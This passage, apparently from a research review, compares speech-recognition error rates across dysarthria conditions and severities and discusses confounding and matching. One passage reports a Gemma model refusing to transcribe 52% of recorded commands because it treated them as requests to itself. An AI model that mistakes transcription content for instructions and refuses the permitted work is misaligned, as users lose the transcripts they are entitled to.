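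CER also fails to measure whether the meaning is preserved. It ranks the two versions of "how do you spell exercise" in the same misleading order as WER. Dropping "not" from the sentence about the deadline reverses its meaning but produces a WER of 17% and a CER of only 11%. A team that wants to win SAPC2 has no extra incentive to avoid such errors, and may reject a correction model that conveys more of what people meant because that model changes more letters.

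The organisers could report SemScore next to CER even if they keep it out of the ranking. There are good arguments for keeping it out, since its weights are uncertain, its entailment model can make mistakes, and it mostly agrees with WER when whole systems are compared. The organisers published the scoring program in 2025, and it needs only the outputs and the references, so they could apply it to the entries they already have. Separate results for speakers with severe speech disorders would be the most useful, because several changes that Nguyen and colleagues tried left the overall result the same but made it worse for people with slow or severely affected speech.

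## Measured accuracy for each condition

A challenge ranks recognisers by one score for all speakers, and that score depends heavily on the speakers' conditions. The organisers of the 2025 challenge also published separate results for Parkinson's disease (PD) and ALS, and two research groups have since compared four or five conditions. All three comparisons use SAP recordings. Results for other languages and diseases come from much smaller tests.

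### Parkinson's disease and ALS in the 2025 challenge

Zheng and colleagues reported results by condition on the second hidden test set. Whisper large-v2, without fine-tuning, had a WER of 17.09% for PD and 16.88% for ALS. The five best systems averaged 10.06% for PD and 7.36% for ALS. Each figure is pooled over all the words its group recorded, so people who recorded more count for more.

The best systems made 41% fewer errors than Whisper for PD and 56% fewer for ALS. The reduction was larger for ALS even though people with PD had supplied 73% of the training audio.

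Whisper got the same share of words wrong for both groups, but its SemScore, which measures how much meaning is preserved, was 77.99 for PD and 74.08 for ALS, so the errors came with a greater loss of meaning for speakers with ALS. With the five best systems, the average SemScore rose to 86.91 for PD and 88.11 for ALS, and the share of wrong words was also lower for ALS. The SemScore difference is only 1.2 points, and the weights in SemScore very likely come from PD speech alone, so the difference in word errors is the more reliable result.

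Zheng and colleagues gave no figures for Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke because the test set had too few speakers with these conditions. However, Whisper's WER for the whole test set was 17.82%, which is higher than its rate for either PD or ALS, so the remaining speakers as a group must have had a higher rate still. Since about three-quarters of the test audio came from people with PD, a rough calculation puts the remaining speakers' rate at 20% or more. The five best systems averaged 10.23% overall, also higher than their rates for PD and ALS, so the remaining speakers still had a higher rate after fine-tuning.

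### All five conditions on 41 speakers

The hidden test sets of SAPC2 include 66 people with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 with stroke and 13 with PD. But teams receive only an overall score for these sets and cannot split it by condition. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set aside 41 speakers from the challenge's development data, for which they had transcripts. On 4,510 recordings of these speakers, they compared the public Parakeet recogniser with a version fine-tuned on data that excluded them.

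The table gives the character error rate (CER) for each condition, with a 95% speaker interval in brackets. To calculate the intervals, Nguyen and colleagues drew 2,000 random groups from the same speakers and looked at how much the error rate varied between groups.

| Condition | Speakers | CER before fine-tuning | CER after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.51% (3.21–13.29) | 4.76% (2.37–7.47) |
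| ALS | 10 | 8.60% (3.82–19.38) | 4.95% (2.02–11.67) |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.73% (10.12–19.74) | 7.00% (5.01–9.72) |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.37% (10.07–40.11) | 8.49% (5.01–14.34) |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.59% (7.44–50.68) | 8.56% (3.00–17.21) |
| All | 41 | 12.16% (8.44–16.75) | 6.09% (4.52–8.00) |

Before fine-tuning, the error rates for cerebral palsy and stroke were more than twice those for PD and ALS, with Down syndrome in between. Whisper large-v3, which Nguyen and colleagues also tested without fine-tuning, had error rates in the same order, from 8.00% for PD to 20.76% for stroke.

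Fine-tuning removed 58% of the errors for cerebral palsy and stroke, 52% for Down syndrome, 42% for ALS and 37% for Parkinson's disease (PD). The accuracy gap between cerebral palsy and PD shrank from 12.9 percentage points to 3.7. Accuracy for PD and ALS ended up nearly equal, whereas in the 2025 challenge accuracy for ALS had risen above that for PD.

The intervals are too wide to rank the conditions. After fine-tuning, the interval for ALS is about 2% to 12%, which includes the measured rates of all five conditions. The stroke figures come from four people, and their interval before fine-tuning is 7% to 51%.

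The fine-tuned figures may also somewhat overstate accuracy. The 2025 test excluded sentences that occurred in the training data, but Nguyen and colleagues do not describe doing so. In a related analysis of 124 new speakers, they found a CER of 2.58% on sentences that had occurred in training and 6.42% on new ones.

Despite these uncertainties, the table helps explain the official scores. The fine-tuned system had a CER of 6.09% on the 41 speakers and 7.87% on the first hidden test set. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results to match the mix of conditions in the hidden sets, the CER for the 41 speakers rose to 6.79%. By this estimate, about 40% of the difference came from the hidden set's smaller share of people with PD.

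Other evidence on stroke mostly concerns aphasia. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Technology‐Based Interventions in Aphasia Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier finding of about 37% WER for continuous speech. Many people with dysarthria after a stroke do not have aphasia, so this figure cannot replace the missing WER for post-stroke dysarthria.

### Twenty-five systems on the same recordings

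The largest comparison by condition comes from Moure, Pokel and colleagues, in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026). They tested 25 systems without fine-tuning on 11,218 recordings that SAP's clinicians had rated. The systems were either ordinary recognisers or audio-language models, which are language models that accept sound as well as text. The recordings came from 249 people with PD, 97 with cerebral palsy, 70 with ALS and 21 with Down syndrome, and none came from people who had had a stroke.

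The table shows the WER of six of these systems. The last row shows the WER of one of them, Mistral's Voxtral-Small, after fine-tuning.

| System | PD | ALS | Down syndrome | Cerebral palsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 7.3% | 17.6% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.8% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 36.5% |
| Voxtral-Small | 7.5% | 18.3% | 25.7% | 34.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.3% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 34.8% |
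| Parakeet 1.1B | 8.8% | 21.6% | 25.8% | 38.5% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 29.4% | 48.6% | 59.8% | 68.8% |
| Voxtral-Small, fine-tuned | 3.7% | 5.9% | 15.2% | 18.0% |

PD had the lowest error rate with all 25 systems. For 23 of them, ALS came next, then Down syndrome, then cerebral palsy. Of the other two, IBM's Granite-Speech 3.3 had practically the same rate for ALS (30.4%) and Down syndrome (30.2%). NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 did slightly worse on Down syndrome than on cerebral palsy, but it often added commentary to its transcripts when given no instructions. The order by SemScore is the same for all 25 systems. With Qwen3-ASR, for example, the score falls from 79.8 for PD to 54.4 for cerebral palsy.

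The differences in accuracy between conditions are large compared with the gains from several years of progress. Wav2Vec2, a 2020 model, had a lower error rate on speech from people with Parkinson's disease than the best of the 25 systems had on speech from people with cerebral palsy.

A recogniser can do well on PD and poorly on ALS. Another IBM recogniser, Granite-Speech 4.1 NAR, was almost as accurate as Whisper large-v3 for PD (8.6% against 8.3%) but much less accurate for ALS (25.4% against 18.2%). An overall score hides such weaknesses when most of the recordings come from people with PD, as 67% did here. Whisper's overall WER was 14.4%, but it would be 21.8% if the four conditions counted equally.

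Whisper's error rate for PD is also much lower here than in the 2025 challenge, where the older large-v2 had 17.09%. Improvements in large-v3 are unlikely to be the reason, because it did worse than large-v2 on the 2025 test as a whole. Averaging may explain part of the difference. Moure and colleagues count every recording equally, whereas long recordings counted for more in 2025 and may have raised the rate for PD. Moure and colleagues also split recordings longer than 30 seconds before giving them to Whisper.

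The SemScores from the two tests are much closer. Before fine-tuning, Whisper scored 78.3 for PD and 71.5 for ALS in the 2026 study, compared with 77.99 and 74.08 in 2025. It therefore captured meaning less accurately for ALS than for PD in both tests. Its word accuracy was about the same for the two conditions only in the 2025 test.

Moure and colleagues divided the 437 speakers into five groups. They fine-tuned Voxtral-Small on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested every speaker with a version trained on other people. The error rate fell by 68% for ALS, 51% for PD, 48% for cerebral palsy and 41% for Down syndrome.

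These results differ from those of Nguyen and colleagues on how far fine-tuning helps the groups with the highest error rates catch up. The ratio of the cerebral palsy error rate to the PD error rate fell from 2.7 to 1.8 in the 41-speaker test, but rose from 4.6 to 4.9 with Voxtral-Small. The training differed greatly. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted a whole recogniser on about 950 hours of speech, while Moure and colleagues adjusted a small part of a much larger model on roughly 9,000 recordings at a time.

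### Error rates by severity

Moure and colleagues also sorted the recordings by severity. They averaged the clinicians' ratings of each recording and rounded the result to a whole number, with 1 meaning within normal limits.

| Mean severity | Recordings | Whisper large-v3 WER | Qwen3-ASR WER | Qwen3-ASR SemScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 5.1% | 4.4% | 87.9 |
| 2 | 7,111 | 12.6% | 11.3% | 75.0 |
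| 3 | 1,436 | 36.2% | 35.7% | 49.2 |
| 4 | 142 | 48.3% | 47.7% | 40.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 80.5% | 73.6% | 40.7 |

The error rate roughly triples between levels 2 and 3. Both recognisers still get most words right at level 3, but judging by the SemScore, much of the meaning seems to be lost. The ten recordings at level 5 are too few for a reliable figure.

Error rates vary more with severity than with diagnosis. Qwen3-ASR's error rate is 11 times as high at level 4 as at level 1, but less than five times as high for cerebral palsy as for PD. Fine-tuning lowers the error rate at every level, but the rate still rises with severity. The fine-tuned Voxtral-Small had a WER of 3.1% on mild recordings (levels 1 and 2), 13.1% on moderate ones (levels 3 and 4) and 61.6% on the 21 that Moure and colleagues classed as severe.

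A graph in the same paper shows that above severity level 2, error rates rise fastest for cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. The paper does not give the underlying numbers, so it is hard to say how much error rates differ between conditions at the same severity.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Speech recognisers can perform very differently on people who share a diagnosis. Doctors can mistake multiple system atrophy, a progressive brain disease, for PD because both make movement slow and stiff. Multiple system atrophy gets worse faster and also affects coordination and functions such as blood pressure. For *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson’s disease*, Šubert, Tykalová and colleagues (2025) recorded 39 people with each disease and 39 healthy people in Prague. Each person spoke Czech for about two minutes on a topic of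 their choice, in a quiet room with a microphone close to the mouth.

Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 37.9% for speakers with multiple system atrophy, 14.8% for those with Parkinson's disease and 13.6% for healthy speakers. A study that combined both patient groups under a heading such as "parkinsonism" would report an average of about 26%, which is too low for multiple system atrophy and too high for Parkinson's disease.

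In the same study, error rates for people with PD and healthy speakers differed by only 1.2 percentage points, too little for the label "PD" to be useful. The participants with PD had not yet started medication, and many had hardly any trouble speaking. On a standard speech rating from 0 (normal) to 4, they averaged 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the healthy speakers and 1.8 for people with multiple system atrophy. The two patient groups had both been ill for about four years but differed greatly in severity, so the study does not show that speech affected by multiple system atrophy is harder to recognise than speech affected by equally severe PD.

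Differences in how participants were selected help to explain why error rates for PD vary so much between studies. SAP admits only people whose speech is audibly affected, while Šubert and colleagues selected people by diagnosis alone.

Moure and colleagues tested whether diagnostic labels help audio-language models by telling the models about the speaker. Some instructions named the condition and described how it usually affects speech, and others added the clinicians' ratings. None of the ten models they tested in detail became meaningfully more accurate without further training. Voxtral-Small's word error rate rose from 13.9% to 18.9% with a full clinical profile, to 19.0% with the profile of someone who had a different condition, and to 17.0% with unrelated text of the same length.

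Training Voxtral-Small on such profiles stopped them from reducing accuracy but brought little benefit. Compared with the version fine-tuned on audio alone, the WER fell from 15.2% to 14.1% for Down syndrome but rose from 18.0% to 18.5% for cerebral palsy. Correct and incorrect profiles still gave practically the same overall result. This model therefore made little use of the profiles, though a diagnosis may still contain information useful for recognition.

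### Huntington's disease and ataxia

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that causes involuntary movements, including in the muscles used for speech. The speech disorder it causes, hyperkinetic dysarthria, is rare in the usual test collections. In *Huntington Disease Automatic Speech Recognition with Biomarker Supervision*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared five recognisers on recordings from a US hospital. Without fine-tuning, Parakeet had a WER of 6.99%, Whisper large-v2 18.44%, and a small multilingual recogniser from Meta 30.46%. Fine-tuning lowered Parakeet's WER to 4.95%.

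Almost all of the difference between Parakeet and Whisper comes from added words. Whisper added about 14 words for every 100 in the reference transcripts, while Parakeet added two. Wrong and missing words together came to about 5% for both.

These figures probably understate the difficulty of Huntington's speech. The test had only 47 recordings, and the collection is mostly controlled or read speech and does not fully cover the most severe cases. About a quarter of the speakers in the collection were healthy, and the researchers kept roughly the same proportion in the test. Others carried the gene but did not yet have clear symptoms. The paper gives no separate error rate for people with clear symptoms.

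Separate figures for ataxic dysarthria are harder still to find. Eight of the 39 people with multiple system atrophy in the Prague study had the form in which poor coordination is the main problem, but the published rate of 37.9% covers all 39. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* fine-tuned Whisper on PD speech and tested it on TORGO's speakers with cerebral palsy or ALS. The WER was 39.56% and the CER 25.08%, both higher than on PD speech. These results are evidence about transfer between conditions, but they do not include a figure for ataxic dysarthria.

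### Other languages

A lack of recordings is the main limit on comparisons outside English. In the inventory by Muller and colleagues, 165 of the 166 speakers with Down syndrome and 97 of the 111 with stroke come from SAP. PD is better covered, but 694 of its 695 speakers use European languages. Only the speakers with cerebral palsy cover a wider range of languages, including Mandarin, Tamil and four African languages.

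Muller and colleagues fine-tuned recognisers for six languages other than English but got a usable result on real dysarthric speech only for Mandarin. They had so few recordings in Hungarian, Italian and Dutch that they used all of them for training. The recogniser they started from did not support another six languages, spoken by 194 people in the inventory.

The Mandarin recogniser had a CER of 33.73% on seven people with cerebral palsy. The speaker interval runs from 17% to 60%, and one person supplied 5,443 of the 7,492 recordings. The speakers came from two collections, with error rates of 15.83% and 36.31%, a factor of 2.3 apart even though the language, condition and recogniser were the same. That is about as large as the difference between PD and cerebral palsy in the 41-speaker English test. Comparing conditions using a different collection for each can therefore be badly misleading.

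The same Mandarin recogniser had a CER of only 4.72% on synthetic speech based on healthy voices, so synthetic speech could not replace real recordings.

Language can also affect accuracy more than diagnosis does. *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (2025) used Google's Chirp 2 to transcribe 101 Canadian recordings of people describing a picture. The WER was 23.2% for people with PD and 14.5% for healthy speakers, but the gap between languages was nearly twice as large, with a WER of 25.7% for French and 9.7% for English. If the share of French speakers differed between people with PD and healthy speakers, language would account for part of the gap between the two groups.

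### Which orderings recur

The table lists each test separately and orders the groups from lowest to highest error rate. The figures are percentages, and only those in the same cell can be directly compared to show differences between conditions.

| Test | Measure | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 challenge, second hidden test set (Zheng and colleagues) | WER | ALS 16.9, PD 17.1 | ALS 7.4, PD 10.1 |
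| 41 SAP speakers, Parakeet (Nguyen and colleagues) | CER | PD 7.5, ALS 8.6, Down syndrome 14.7, cerebral palsy 20.4, stroke 20.6 | PD 4.8, ALS 5.0, Down syndrome 7.0, cerebral palsy 8.5, stroke 8.6 |
| 437 SAP speakers, Voxtral-Small (Moure and colleagues) | WER | PD 7.5, ALS 18.3, Down syndrome 25.7, cerebral palsy 34.7 | PD 3.7, ALS 5.9, Down syndrome 15.2, cerebral palsy 18.0 |
| 117 Czech speakers, Whisper large-v2 (Šubert and colleagues) | WER | Healthy 13.6, PD 14.8, multiple system atrophy 37.9 | Not tested |
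| 101 Canadian recordings, Chirp 2 (*Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?*) | WER | Healthy 14.5, PD 23.2 | Not tested |

In both of the larger breakdowns, every recogniser had a lower error rate for speakers with PD than for those with Down syndrome or cerebral palsy, and a lower rate for ALS than for cerebral palsy. The overall scores from 2025 fit this pattern, since the speakers with neither PD nor ALS must have had the highest error rate as a group. The three tests are not fully independent, because they all draw on SAP and some people may appear in more than one.

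The ranking of PD and ALS differed across the three tests. Accuracy for ALS was equal to or higher than for PD in the 2025 test, slightly lower in the 41-speaker test, and much lower in the 437-speaker test. But fine-tuned systems removed a larger share of the errors for ALS than for PD in all three.

Nearly every recogniser has a lower error rate for speakers with Down syndrome than for speakers with cerebral palsy. However, SAP gives the speakers with Down syndrome easier text to read, so the order might change if both groups read the same text. Speakers who have had a stroke have the highest error rate in the only test that includes them, but that test included only four of them.

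## Diagnosis, severity and training data as explanations

In both of the larger SAP comparisons, recognisers made more errors for people with cerebral palsy than for people with PD. Cerebral palsy itself may not be the cause, because the people who had it may also have had more severe dysarthria. Cerebral palsy may also distort speech in ways that recognisers handle especially badly, or the recognisers may have been trained on too little speech from people with the condition. The sentences and microphones may have differed too. The remedy depends on the explanation. If severity is to blame, developers need more recordings of severely dysarthric speech, whatever the diagnosis. If the problem is a distortion specific to cerebral palsy, they need recordings of more speakers with that condition, including mild cases.

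### How severity can reverse a comparison

Suppose researchers test a recogniser on people with PD and people with ALS, and everyone records the same number of words. The figures in this table are invented.

| Group | WER if mild | WER if severe | Share of speakers who are mild | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 6% | 42% | 80% | 13.2% |
| ALS | 5% | 38% | 40% | 24.8% |

The overall rates follow from the shares:

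PD: 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 42% = 13.2%

ALS: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 38% = 24.8%

The recogniser is more accurate for ALS than for PD among both mild and severe speakers, yet its overall error rate is nearly twice as high for ALS. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because severe speech causes more errors and a larger share of the ALS group has severe speech. Severity is therefore a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison between the two diagnoses because it is related to both diagnosis and errors. If 80% of the ALS group were mild, as in the PD group, the error rate for ALS would be 11.6%, lower than the rate for PD.

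A smaller difference between the groups can also produce the reversal. With these error rates and 80% of PD speakers mild, ALS has the higher overall error rate whenever fewer than about 75% of its speakers are mild. A test with a few dozen speakers per condition could easily have an imbalance of that size by chance.

### How closely errors follow severity

Diagnosis alone cannot explain error rates, which vary widely among people with the same diagnosis. Phukon and colleagues ran a small version of Whisper on SAP's first release, in which every speaker had PD. The WER rose about sixfold with severity, from 10.72% for speakers of very low severity to 19.64% for low, 39.29% for medium and 68.39% for high.

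However, *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* explains that researchers, not clinicians, assigned these severity bands, based on each speaker's CER with a recogniser trained on audiobooks. A CER below 10% meant very low severity, and one above 40% meant high. A noisy room or an unfamiliar accent could therefore put someone in a higher band. Part of the sixfold difference shows only that speakers with high error rates on one recogniser also have high error rates on another.

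Error rates still rise with severity when people judge it, including when Moure and colleagues used clinicians' ratings. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial systems using the severity labels supplied with TORGO. Word error rates were 1–8% for speakers labelled mild, 18–32% for those labelled moderate and 52–69% for those labelled severe.

Severity also affects how much fine-tuning helps. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 124 new speakers by Whisper's CER and compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning. The table covers only sentences that were not in the training data.

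| Whisper's CER for the speaker | Speakers | Parakeet CER before | Parakeet CER after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 37 | 2.38% | 1.91% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.57% | 4.04% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.00% | 10.89% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.88% | 30.62% | 41% |

Nguyen and colleagues had a good reason to group speakers by Whisper's accuracy and then measure a different recogniser. Some speakers fall into the worst group partly because Whisper happened to do unusually badly on their recordings. This inflates Whisper's error rate for that group, so comparing a fine-tuned model's error rate with it would exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning.

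This pattern could produce differences between conditions even if fine-tuning worked the same way for every diagnosis. Errors would fall by a larger share for conditions with more hard-to-recognise speakers. Consistent with this, recognition in the 41-speaker test improved most for speakers with cerebral palsy and stroke, who had the highest initial error rates. But Moure and colleagues found that recognition improved more for speakers with ALS than for those with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, even though the ALS group started with a lower error rate.

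A rough check using their figures suggests that severity level alone does not explain the whole advantage of PD. People with PD made about 7,500 of the 11,218 recordings, but only 2,519 recordings from all conditions together were at level 1, the mildest. The mildest mix the PD group could have had would include all the level 1 recordings, with the rest of its recordings at level 2. If errors depended only on severity level, Qwen3-ASR's WER for PD with that mix would be 9.0%, but the measured rate was 7.3%. For Whisper large-v3, the same calculation gives 10.1%, against a measured 8.3%.

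PD speech was thus easier to recognise than expected from its severity level. This may be due to the coarseness of the levels rather than the diagnosis. Average ratings of 1.6 and 2.4 both round to level 2, and the PD recordings may have clustered at the milder end. The averages also do not all cover the same speech features, because SAP uses a separate list for Down syndrome. Even so, a recogniser's error rate for each condition cannot be predicted from severity levels alone.

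### Speech patterns specific to a condition

If diagnosis matters beyond severity, people with different conditions should sound different even when their speech is equally impaired. Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026), in *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable*, looked for such differences in 3,374 people, including healthy speakers, from 25 collections in 12 languages. They used HuBERT, a neural network that represents each short slice of speech as a list of numbers. Their method has three steps:

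1. Software finds where each speech sound begins and ends, and averages HuBERT's numbers over that sound.
2. Recordings of healthy people show which combination of numbers best separates two kinds of sound, such as nasal sounds like /m/ and oral ones like /b/.
3. For each speaker, a score called d′ ("d-prime") measures how well that combination still separates the two kinds. It is the distance between their averages divided by the typical spread around them.

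Someone whose "toe" sounds like "no" would have a low d′ for nasality.

People with PD kept their consonants more distinct, on average across five contrasts, than people with any of the other four conditions. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations for ALS, 0.70 for cerebral palsy, 0.98 for stroke and 1.05 for Down syndrome. The groups with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke were almost indistinguishable. Recognisers likewise tend to have their lowest error rates on PD and their highest on those three conditions.

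This average falls as severity rises, so the result might only reflect milder impairment in the speakers with PD. To check, Muller and colleagues compared speakers labelled as moderate. Those with PD had kept the contrasts in nasality and voicing (/b/ versus /p/) fairly well, but had lost more of the contrast in manner (/t/ versus /s/). In those with cerebral palsy, the loss was spread more evenly across all the consonant contrasts.

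This is the best evidence that the conditions affect speech in different ways, but it comes from few people, and their severity labels are often missing or inconsistent. Only 182 speakers in the whole collection had a moderate label, and 1,045 of the 1,233 SAP speakers had no clinical severity rating. The labels also mean different things in different collections. English and Mandarin speakers with "severe" cerebral palsy kept 18–29% of the healthy level of contrast, compared with 55–74% for Swahili speakers with the same label.

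Similarity across languages does not show that a profile is specific to one condition, which weakens the paper's claim that each condition has a stable profile. The PD profiles from six languages were very similar, but they were just as similar when the researchers shuffled the diagnoses within each language. Healthy speakers' profiles were also nearly as similar across languages.

The profiles also reveal little about an individual. Muller and colleagues tried to sort 2,928 people into the five conditions and a healthy group by their consonant scores. They judged the result by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most members of a group without including many others. F1 averaged 0.226 over the six groups and was below 0.03 for PD, Down syndrome and stroke. The conditions differ on average, but people within each condition vary so much that the diagnosis is a poor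 guide to how someone speaks.

Differences between conditions can still affect a model trained on many speakers. In *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech*, Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026) trained four models to classify speech as healthy, mild, moderate or severe. They trained one on all conditions together and each of the others on a single condition (cerebral palsy, PD or ALS) plus healthy speech. The table shows the average F1 over the four severity classes.

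| Condition tested | Model trained on all conditions | Model trained on that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 0.676 | 0.829 |
| PD | 0.511 | 0.715 |
| ALS | 0.596 | 0.788 |

The specialised models performed better even though the mixed model was trained on about three to five times as many speakers with dysarthria. Part of their advantage came from differences between the test sets. When the researchers tested both models on the same speakers, the advantage shrank to 0.109 for cerebral palsy, 0.091 for ALS and only 0.007 for PD. None of the shared PD speakers had moderate or severe dysarthria, so this comparison could hardly reveal a difference in how well the models grade severity.

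Inconsistent severity labels, as well as differences in speech between conditions, may explain the mixed model's poor results. Clinicians measure severity differently in different conditions, and software supplied many of the training labels. On 415 speakers with PD, those software labels agreed with clinicians' labels barely more than chance would predict. A recogniser doesn't have this problem, because a transcript means the same thing whatever the diagnosis. The experiment gives no reason to expect separate recognisers for each condition to work better than a shared one.

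### Telling a model the diagnosis

If each condition changes speech in a typical way, an audio-language model might transcribe better when it knows the diagnosis. In their tests, Moure and colleagues included such features in the instructions. For a speaker with cerebral palsy, for example, they mentioned imprecise consonants, distorted vowels and irregular rhythm.

Without further training, seven of the ten models tested in detail did worse when given the speaker's diagnosis. The other three improved by at most 0.6 percentage points. WER changed most for a version of Google's Gemma 4 that reasons before answering, rising from 30.2% to 51.0%. When given the full clinical profile, which adds the clinicians' ratings, another Gemma model refused to transcribe 52% of the recorded commands, treating them as requests to itself.

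IBM's Granite-Speech 3.3, which was not among the ten, improved when given the diagnosis, with its error rate falling from 23.7% to 21.3%. Researchers need to test a wrong diagnosis as well to find out whether such a change comes from the diagnosis or from having more instructions. Moure and colleagues did not do this with Granite, but they did with a small Gemma model and Voxtral-Small.

The small Gemma model's results were similar to Voxtral-Small's. Its WER was 30.2% with audio alone, 37.2% with the correct profile, 38.3% with the wrong one and 36.1% with unrelated text of the same length. Adding transcription instructions of that length left its WER at 30.2%. The harm therefore came from text that wasn't about how to transcribe, and it made little difference whether the medical details were true.

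After fine-tuning on such profiles, the small Gemma model used some of the information. Its WER was about 0.5 percentage points lower with a correct full profile than with a wrong one. When the profile contained only the diagnosis and description, the difference was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The useful information seems to have come from the clinicians' ratings of the individual recording rather than the name of the condition.

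Moure and colleagues argue that clinical profiles help most on difficult recordings. Among recordings on which the fine-tuned audio-only version of Voxtral-Small had a WER above 40%, the version with profiles had a WER 11.7 points lower. At least part of this gain must come from selecting recordings on which the audio-only version had done badly, because a version with different errors would look better on them even if it were no better overall. The small losses on easy recordings fit this explanation too. After they accounted for difficulty, the speaker's condition explained less than 1.5% of the variation in how much a profile helped.

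Alsayegh and Masood's results also suggest that medical information does not explain why an instruction works. Their longest instruction described the speech to GPT-4o as dysarthric and said it might be slurred, slow or imprecise. Their shortest asked for a word-for-word English transcript without mentioning a disorder. The two worked about equally well on severely impaired speech, mainly because both stopped GPT-4o from switching to other languages.

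### Training data and transfer between conditions

A shortage of training speech is the most hopeful explanation because researchers can collect more. It explains part of the gap between dysarthric and typical speech, since fine-tuning on dysarthric speech lowers error rates for every condition tested. It explains much less of the difference between conditions.

In the 2025 challenge, people with PD supplied 73.4% of the training speech, yet the best systems removed a larger share of Whisper's errors for ALS than for PD. Zheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the ALS speakers in the test varied less. The difference isn't explained by some people recording more than others, because when every speaker counts equally, the winning system still lowered the WER by 69% for ALS (from 16.29% to 5.05%) and by 48% for PD (from 18.47% to 9.61%). But the test had only 50 speakers, and most of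 its speech came from people with PD, so the ALS result depends on a small group.

The differences between conditions were also present before Whisper and Parakeet were trained on any SAP recordings, so the balance of conditions in SAP cannot be the original cause. The recognisers' general training data may have included more speech resembling mild PD than speech resembling severe cerebral palsy. In that case, severity and training data are the same explanation, because the recognisers do worst on the speech least like their training data.

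More training speech can also help by including sentences that are later used in testing. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered the CER for new speakers from 16.18% to 2.58% (a reduction of 84%) on sentences that appeared in the training data, and from 9.89% to 6.42% (35%) on new sentences. Many of the repeated sentences were short commands, which may account for some of the difference. If people with one condition read more of the repeated sentences than people with another, fine-tuning will seem to suit their speech better.

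The clearest way to study transfer between conditions is to train on one and test on another. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* reports that a Whisper model fine-tuned only on PD speech had a WER of 10.71% on new speakers with PD and 39.56% on TORGO's speakers with cerebral palsy or ALS. The TORGO results depend heavily on severity, so poor transfer may not be the only reason for the higher WER.

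| TORGO speakers | Severity label | WER |
|---|---|---|
| F03, F04, M03 | Mild | 8.56% |
| M05 | Moderate | 42.60% |
| F01, M01, M02 | Moderate to severe | 57.26% |
| M04 | Severe | 76.40% |

Although the model was not trained on speech from anyone with the three mild speakers' conditions, it was slightly more accurate for them than for people with PD on average. Within PD, its WER also rose with severity, from 7.12% in the lowest band to 30.51% in the highest. Much of the gap between the two collections may therefore be due to the number of severe speakers in TORGO.

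The experiment cannot show how much the PD training helped, because the paper gives no TORGO result for the same model without it. Alsayegh and Masood ran a larger Whisper model without fine-tuning, and its WER was 52.9% for the four speakers they classed as severe. The model trained on PD speech averaged 62.0% for the same four. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different versions of Whisper and scored the recordings differently. Still, nothing here suggests that PD training greatly improved recognition of severe speech caused by cerebral palsy or ALS.

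F03, one of the eight speakers, is rated mild in one study and moderate in the other. Her WER was 20.21%, so moving her to the moderate group would reduce the mild group's average from 8.56% to 2.7%. With groups this small, a comparison at equal severity can depend on how one person is classified.

### Comparing people who are alike in other ways

Matching means comparing groups that differ in one characteristic but are alike in the others recorded. No published test has done this thoroughly for the five conditions, but a study of other groups shows what it can reveal. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 paid speakers. Fair-speech's creators had found that the error rate was about twice as high for men as for women. It was also higher for people aged 31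 to 45 than for any other age group, which is odd because voices change little in middle age.

Herron and colleagues ran three recognisers and compared speakers who shared every recorded characteristic except one. After this matching, the gaps by age and gender disappeared, but the gap for Black speakers remained with all three recognisers. The men in Fair-speech were much more likely than the women to be African American, so the original gender gap probably reflected ethnicity at least in part.

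Matching also helped to explain why people with some other first languages seemed to be understood better than native English speakers. Once the researchers separated native speakers by ethnicity, only Black native speakers had clearly worse results. The other gaps disappeared, but this does not prove that recognisers are equally accurate for those groups, because matching leaves few speakers in each comparison and the results varied widely. Herron and colleagues also excluded speakers with extremely high error rates, which in a test of dysarthric speech could remove the people with the most severe dysarthria.

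Adjusting for severity is harder to justify than adjusting for ethnicity. It makes sense to remove the effect of ethnicity from a comparison of men and women, because being a man does not make someone African American. But ALS makes speech severely dysarthric, which is one of the ways the disease leads to recognition errors. Adjusting for severity therefore removes part of the effect that researchers may want to measure.

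Adjusted and unadjusted gaps therefore have different uses. In the invented example, someone with ALS can expect an error rate nearly twice that of someone with PD, even though the recogniser would do slightly worse on equally severe PD speech. A company can use the unadjusted gap to find out which customers it serves badly. To decide whether to collect more ALS speech or more severely impaired speech of any kind, an engineer needs the gap at equal severity.

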